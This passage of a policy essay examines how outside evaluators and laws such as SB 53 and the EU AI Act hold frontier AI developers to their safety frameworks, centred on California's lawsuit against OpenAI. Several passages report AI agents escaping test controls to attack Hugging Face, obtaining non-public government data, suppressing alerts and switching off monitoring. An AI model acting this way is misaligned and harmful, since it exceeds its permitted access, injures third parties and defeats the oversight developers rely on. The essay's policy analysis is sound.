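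Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot choose someone else.

Access also gives a small team more material than it can read, so six people with access to everything could still miss a problem in millions of transcripts. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they acknowledged the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

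### Who controls the assessors?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve those who review Risk Reports. OpenAI also approves individual members of some assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict with the company, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

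Money can create the same problem. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that the companies give it free access to models. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR could therefore lose a company's goodwill without losing funding, but it would lose the access that its work depends on.

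Other assessors have closer commercial ties to developers. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of it, yet it is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but its parent company would have much to lose from a falling-out with Anthropic. The closest case at OpenAI is Goodfire. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

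Control over publication varies more than the word "independent" would suggest:

| Work | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| METR's pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitors | OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. |
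| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Companies approved which unpublished evidence could appear but had no editorial control. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. |
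| METR at Anthropic | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the content. |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these, and they took some negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR then publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and be open about redactions. It told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe the limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

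Evaluators are also trying to agree on minimum terms among themselves. METR, Transluce, the research organisation RAND and others formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency. A common standard would make it harder for a company to reject a demanding evaluator in favour of one that accepts worse terms.

The rights that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced give assessors access and let them publish findings, but the companies still decide what to do about a bad finding. After the test of its monitors, OpenAI reported that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. On a second visit, they could have tried the same attacks again.

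An inconclusive finding is even easier for a developer to ignore. If Apollo reports that it could not tell whether OpenAI's models had worked against their developers, OpenAI could truthfully announce that outsiders had found no evidence that they had. OpenAI could prevent this by stating before the report appears that it will treat any claim Apollo cannot verify as unproven in its safety case.

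## Can outsiders enforce the rules?

METR or Apollo can report that a developer has broken its own rules, but neither can fine the company or order it to change. Governments and courts can if the company has also broken a law, but until recently, ignoring a voluntary framework was not illegal.

Lawmakers can require a company to follow the rules it publishes, as California did in 2025. Officials can also use ordinary consumer law to argue that a company deceived the public by describing safety measures it did not carry out. The European Union imposes its own duties and lets companies show that they meet them by following an agreed code.

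### What California requires

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks state law.

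| What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Review its framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | By the time it deploys the model |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets |
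| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Alert the police or another suitable authority to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. It could lawfully set a very high threshold or rarely invite outside testers, as long as it published and followed that policy.

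SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The statute gives no such defence for failing to follow the framework itself.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Nobody else can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog group that finds a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public version.

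Lawmakers softened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith defence, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models, and the state now receives summaries of those assessments in confidence.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Without deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale, an incident must be reported only if a model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

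California could argue that OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape from its own controls. OpenAI could answer that its agents mostly exploited technical flaws and deceived nobody. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported the attack under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries of these reports, but only in anonymised and combined form.

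### OpenAI's legal and voluntary promises

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document that also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

This division affects which promises California can enforce directly. Both documents define the thresholds for cyberattacks in almost the same words, with High and Critical renamed Tier 2 and Tier 3. But the governance framework omits OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless further measures reduce the risk enough. If a court accepted OpenAI's division, the promise to halt development, which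 is the company's strictest, would remain voluntary.

The attorney general could argue that the two documents should be read together. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on deployments. OpenAI could reply that referring to a document doesn't make every sentence in it legally binding. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, since it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

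### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute early in 2026 showed how hard it can be to prove that a company broke its framework, even when the text is public. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time applied its safeguards for a High level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. But Sam Altman wrote that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported.

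The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It cited the clause in the Preparedness Framework that requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI had triggered the clause but did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

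OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the clause. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction.

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because the clause ties the requirement to the cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, since a misaligned model can do less damage if it cannot carry out a long attack alone. However, OpenAI also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as suited to long-running tasks that involve research and tools, which makes the exception harder to rely on. This doesn't prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, because users can steer it during such tasks.

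OpenAI's explanation was also in the wrong place if it added a condition to the framework, because SB 53 required the company to publish the modified framework and justify the change. The law didn't require this if OpenAI was only explaining an existing condition. Whether the requirement applied therefore depends on what the original clause meant, and OpenAI wrote that clause before any law required it to follow the framework.

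No court has ruled on either reading. Only the attorney general could have brought the case, and the lawsuit his office filed in November centres on later events. In the meantime, the same clause came into question again after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune reported in July that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place for internal use.

Enforcing such clauses too strictly could discourage caution. OpenAI had applied the High safeguards without being sure it needed to. If a precautionary rating exposes a company to a penalty, its staff may wait for firmer evidence next time. A regulator could reduce that risk by giving a company a short period to complete its safeguards after it declares a precautionary rating, if it restricts the model until then.

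### The European Union's route

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU to evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, regardless of what a company has promised.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the obligations in the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. Signatories write a safety and security framework, assess each covered model and give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

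OpenAI says it records its reasons for accepting a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might fail. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the code, it commits to drafting and carrying out a plan to correct this.

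Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

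The Commission has broader powers than California because it can judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, not only whether they match the company's own framework. But the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The prototype in the July attack was never meant for sale, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover its testing. California's rules on internal use apply more directly to such a case, though the possible penalty is far smaller.

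### New York and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. The state will set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

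There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. A signatory that ignored its auditor would not have to pay a fine or delay a release under the accord. Consumer law might still apply if the company falsely claimed in public to be keeping the accord.

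### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. Neither claim depends on SB 53, although a breach of another law can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

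California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state's case that OpenAI misled the public depends heavily on the company's statements about safety. OpenAI had assured people that it kept experimental models in secure test environments and monitored them robustly. The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections during testing, ignored or missed signs of escapes, and failed to follow its internal policies.

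In this way, a promise can have legal consequences even if no law requires the company to keep it. The state has to show that OpenAI's safety statements were likely to mislead people about what the company was doing, but it doesn't have to treat them as a contract.

The qualifications in a company's public statements can therefore matter in court. California would have a weaker case if OpenAI had said only that it monitored many of its training runs than if it had told the public that it constantly monitored all its tests. The judge will have to look at the exact statements, who was likely to read them, and what those readers would have understood.

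California also uses OpenAI's later admissions. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These reports help show that the danger continues, but they are weaker evidence on whether OpenAI's statements before the July attack were misleading.

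The number of incidents is also disputed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The gap would damage OpenAI most if it had presented the 27 as a complete list.

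The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. California argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's value to society. Among other incidents, it alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. A court would have to decide whether public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares, applies to a series of computer intrusions.

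Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it was transparent with the attorney general's office and answered its requests, according to the Turkish news report *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (TRT Haber). A judge can settle this more easily than an outside assessor because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over the records.

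California wants court orders to stop the practices it considers unlawful and remove the danger to the public. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that OpenAI would have to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

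Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the state appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He listed the company's technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so he has a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but that complaint does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

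No court has ruled on the claims. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta defended the lawsuit in his newsletter later that week. The newsletter added little to the case.

### Other states, private groups and the FTC

States other than California are also investigating. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

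At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT, the Associated Press reports. Florida, which filed the first state lawsuit against the company, accuses OpenAI and Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Such lawsuits can cover failures far below the threshold in SB 53 or a frontier safety framework, such as a chatbot encouraging one person's delusions.

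A few days before California sued, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. They want the companies to pause further development, arguing that the companies cannot sufficiently control their systems. A private group often has to show that it was harmed itself before a court will hear its case, whereas an attorney general can sue on behalf of the public.

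On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An inquiry is not a finding that a company broke the law. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC can act against deceptive statements even when a company made them voluntarily. It usually responds to a company's first deception by seeking an order to stop, and it can pursue penalties if the company later breaks the order. A settlement could therefore turn a company's safety promises into duties that the FTC can enforce for years.

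### How much would a penalty hurt?

A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $76,000 a minute. At that rate, its revenue would cover SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation in about 13 minutes, and the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill in a little over two hours.

A company that spends more than it earns has less money to spare than its revenue suggests, and the state could also find several violations in one episode. But a developer that skipped a test to release a month earlier could easily gain more than $1 million, so the penalty alone would not deter a company that cared only about money.

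The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The Commission would have to justify the amount by the seriousness and duration of the breach, and the company could challenge it in court. Still, executives have to take a possible fine of that size seriously, even if they would ignore a $1 million penalty.

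California's $2,500 penalty per violation can add up to a large sum, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of violations. OpenAI would probably argue that a general statement about safety research differs from marketing a medical device to patients and doctors.

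An injunction could cost OpenAI more than any of these fines. A judge might forbid the company to run certain tests until it can show that the models are isolated and monitored, and could hold it in contempt if it ignored the order. In September, OpenAI chose to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A court could order a similar halt and have someone other than OpenAI decide when it ends.

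Courts are poorly suited to emergencies, however. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had already rebuilt much of its research environment. A judge also has to rely on experts to decide which safeguards are sufficient, and a detailed order could become outdated with the next model. An order that required OpenAI to achieve a stated result, such as monitoring every test in which agents can attack other systems, would stay useful longer than one that specified the software.

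Enforcement can also damage a company's reputation, even before a judgment. Customers who let an AI agent into their systems have to trust the developer's account of how it behaves. If the records California is seeking showed that OpenAI had hidden serious incidents, some customers might leave, whatever the penalty. Investors who lose money can also sue listed companies, which now include Anthropic, over materially false statements.

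Reputational pressure is uneven, though. A large business can compare suppliers and demand evidence, but most people who use a chatbot will never read a complaint about its developer's test environment. A company with the best model may also keep its customers despite a scandal. Public findings are therefore more useful alongside orders and fines than in place of them.

### Do enforceable promises become smaller?

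If a state can punish a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to 30 days of testing and stops after 25, while another commits to "appropriate" testing and stops after five. Under SB 53, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although it tested five times as long.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains some of the cautious wording this would encourage. Under the framework, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, and OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. OpenAI could hardly violate these provisions, because they don't require it to do either. The promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, which would be much easier to break, appears only in the voluntary document.

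Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If it had kept the promise in the framework that California enforces, the attorney general could have sued it for failing to pause. This fits the objection, but the timing alone can't show that fear of a lawsuit changed the policy. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and had already weakened the promise before the law existed.

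There is also evidence against the objection. OpenAI did not make its cybersecurity and biology thresholds vaguer when it put them in a legal document. It also brought back manipulation as a risk it covers, although it plans to rely mostly on monitoring after release instead of tests beforehand. Since a large developer has to publish a framework and justify any material change, it cannot quietly abandon the subject.

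A company that promises little can still be liable. California's nuisance claim would be possible even if OpenAI had never published a safety policy, and the EU's duties apply even to developers that reject the code. Careful wording becomes less useful to a company the more the law can act on dangerous conduct itself.

Courts could also make vague wording less attractive. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, OpenAI would have less to gain from calling its clause on misalignment ambiguous. SB 53 does not require this, and a framework is not a contract, so the courts or the legislature would have to choose this approach.

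The objection is therefore a good argument against relying only on SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. It is a weaker argument against enforcement in general, because lawmakers can set minimum requirements that companies cannot remove. For example, California could require developers to monitor every test in which a model can attack other systems. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to monitor the evaluations in which the July attack began, whether or not its framework mentioned them.
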